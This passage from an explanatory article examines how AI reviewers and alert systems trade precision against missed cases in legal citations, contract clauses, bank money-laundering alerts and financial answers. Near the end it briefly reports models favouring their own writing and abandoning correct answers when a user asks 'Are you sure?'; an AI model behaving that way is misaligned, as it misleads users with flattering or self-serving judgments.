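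The test didn't cover decisions that later courts had overturned, so it gives no error rate for outdated authority. A sensible system would look up every citation automatically, because this takes little time. It could then compare each claim with the text of the decision and show the lawyer the passage whenever the two seem to conflict. The lawyer still has to read the important cases, but can start with those the model is most likely to have misstated.

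### Contracts, where every clause can earn a warning

A critic can find even more to object to in a contract than in a brief, because almost any clause could be clearer or more favourable to the client. A tool that looks for "risks" can therefore flag nearly every clause without making a false statement.

Suppose a contract has 60 clauses, three of which the client should renegotiate. A tool that flags all 60 finds every problem, but its precision is 5% and it doesn't show which three matter. If the lawyer spends two minutes on each flag, the 57 useless ones take nearly two hours.

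The tool needs a standard to compare the contract with. Many legal departments keep a playbook, a list of the terms they prefer and the ones they refuse. If the playbook caps the client's liability at the value of the contract, the tool can flag a clause with no cap and ignore one that states that cap in unusual wording. It should also list missing required terms, which a clause-by-clause review can easily overlook.

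More specific questions also make the answers easier to check. In ContractNLI, a test that Demir describes, a model must decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. A reviewer could check in the same way whether the supplier may raise prices without notice, and show the lawyer the relevant clause. Tests like this measure how well models read contracts, but not whether lawyers want the resulting flags or how many they read before they start to skim.

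### Money-laundering alerts

Banks dealt with large numbers of mostly useless warnings long before language models. They use software to look for signs of money laundering, which is disguising the origin of criminal money. In the United States, for example, a bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer who makes several deposits of $9,500 may be trying to avoid a report. The software raises an alert, and an analyst looks at the customer's history and either closes the alert or passes it on for investigation. The investigation may end in a suspicious activity report to the government.

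Companies that sell monitoring software often claim that 90% or 95% of alerts are false, without citing a source. One of the few traceable figures comes from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, which surveyed 19 banks for a 2018 report. Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts.

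This suggests a precision of roughly 4%, but neither number measures actual crime. Several alerts can lead to one report, banks may file reports to protect themselves, and some alerts that analysts close may involve real laundering. The survey is also old, and a banking group has an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome.

The industry's "false-positive rate" also differs from the false-alarm rate used for critics so far. Suppose a bank handles a million transactions a month, its software raises 10,000 alerts, each about one transaction, and 400 of them deserve a report. The industry would call this a 96% false-positive rate, because 9,600 of the 10,000 alerts were useless. But the software flagged fewer than 1% of the innocent transactions. As with radiology reports, precision is low mainly because real cases are rare.

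### Why banks accept so many false alerts

US banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they know or have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime. The law protects them from customer lawsuits over a report, so an unnecessary report mostly means extra work. Banks that fail to report can face heavy penalties, and in Britain an employee of a regulated firm who doesn't report a suspicion can go to prison.

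TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transaction volume unmonitored for years. The whole system had failed, and a bank wouldn't normally face such a penalty for one missed alert. Still, the penalty shows why a compliance department worries more about missed cases than wasted hours.

Under the expected-value rule, a 4% chance of finding something can easily justify reviewing an alert. If, to use invented figures, a review costs $20 of an analyst's time and missing a reportable case costs the bank $2,000 on average, an alert is worth reviewing whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being reportable. A bank can therefore reasonably review alerts that are nearly always false.

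The calculation covers only what the bank pays. Police receive more reports than they can follow up, and innocent customers may have payments delayed or accounts closed. US law also forbids banks from telling customers about a report, so they may never learn why. If the calculation fully counted these harms, the best threshold would be higher.

### Letting a language model sort the alerts

A language model could read an alert and the customer's records and recommend whether to close the alert. It might detect, for example, that a restaurant deposits a similar amount of cash every Monday. Suppose it closes 60% of the 9,600 useless alerts and, by mistake, 2% of the 400 that deserve a report.

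| | Before sorting | Left for analysts | Closed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless alerts | 9,600 | 3,840 | 5,760 |
| Reportable alerts | 400 | 392 | 8 |
| Share reportable | 4% | 9.3% | 0.14% |

Analysts would read less than half as many alerts, which would save the bank about $115,000 at $20 per alert. Sorting would pay for itself unless the missed reports cost more than about $14,400 each on average. But a regulator might not accept missed reports in exchange for savings, and if all eight missed cases involved the same criminal group, the damage could be much greater than eight times the average.

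The misses would also be hard to notice. If the bank rechecked a random 500 of the alerts the model had closed, it would miss all eight reportable cases about half the time. It would need to recheck thousands to have a good chance of estimating the miss rate, and should include more of the alerts that could involve serious crime.

Such systems are also hard to study because researchers seldom know which customers were really laundering money. They often have to treat analysts' past decisions as correct. They then count a model's answer as correct when it repeats an analyst's mistake, and as a false alarm when it detects laundering the analyst missed. Simulated transactions avoid this problem because the researcher decides who is guilty, but they may be easier to classify than real ones.

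The experiments on critics described earlier did not use bank alerts, so their results can't replace the invented rates in this example. A bank could measure its own rates by running the model silently while analysts keep reading every alert, as Penda Health did with its clinicians. It could also have the model rank alerts by urgency without closing any. This would save less time, but a mistake would delay a case instead of hiding it.

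### Checking a figure and checking advice

Some chatbot answers about a company's accounts are easy to verify. If a chatbot reports that revenue grew by 12%, from $480 million to $552 million, a calculator will show that the growth was 15%. A system can recompute every such figure without relying on a model's judgment.

A correct calculation can still use the wrong numbers. The $480 million might be profit instead of revenue, or cover nine months instead of twelve. To catch these mistakes, the system has to trace the figure to the company's official filing and check the label, the period and the units. Companies also sometimes restate their results, so a figure that matches last year's report may be out of date. As with legal citations, an exact match proves only that the number appears in the document.

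Some financial terms have no fixed meaning, which limits even this kind of check. Two companies may calculate "adjusted earnings" differently, so both figures can match the companies' filings and still be misleading to compare. The system should flag the difference in definition instead of calling either number wrong.

Investment advice is much harder to verify. Suppose a chatbot recommends that a user put most of their savings into a fund of technology shares, and the user asks whether this is sound. No filing contains the answer, and the fund's price a year later wouldn't settle the question, because both good and reckless advice can make or lose money.

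Asking the same model again would not show whether its advice suits the person who asked, and may mislead. The analysis that UA.News describes also found that recent models favour their own writing over other people's more strongly than earlier models did. A sceptical prompt could instead make the model reject good advice, as happened when models abandoned correct answers after a user asked "Are you sure?"

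There is little evidence on self-critique in this field. The experiments described earlier used school arithmetic, logic puzzles and other general tasks. School problems include all the numbers needed to solve them, while a question about a company may require finding one figure among hundreds. The recovery and harm rates from those tests therefore can't show how often self-critique would improve a financial answer. To measure that, researchers would need to count how many answers revision corrects and how many it makes wrong on questions drawn from real filings, and compare revision from memory with revision after a lookup.

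Parts of an investment recommendation can still be checked. If $100,000 grows by 5% a year before fees, after 20 years it would be worth about $199,000 in a fund that charges 1.5% a year and about $255,000 in one that charges 0.2%. If the chatbot recommended the expensive fund without mentioning the fee, a flag with those two amounts would be useful. A note that the advice assumes the user won't need the money for ten years would also be useful, because the user can tell at once whether that is true.
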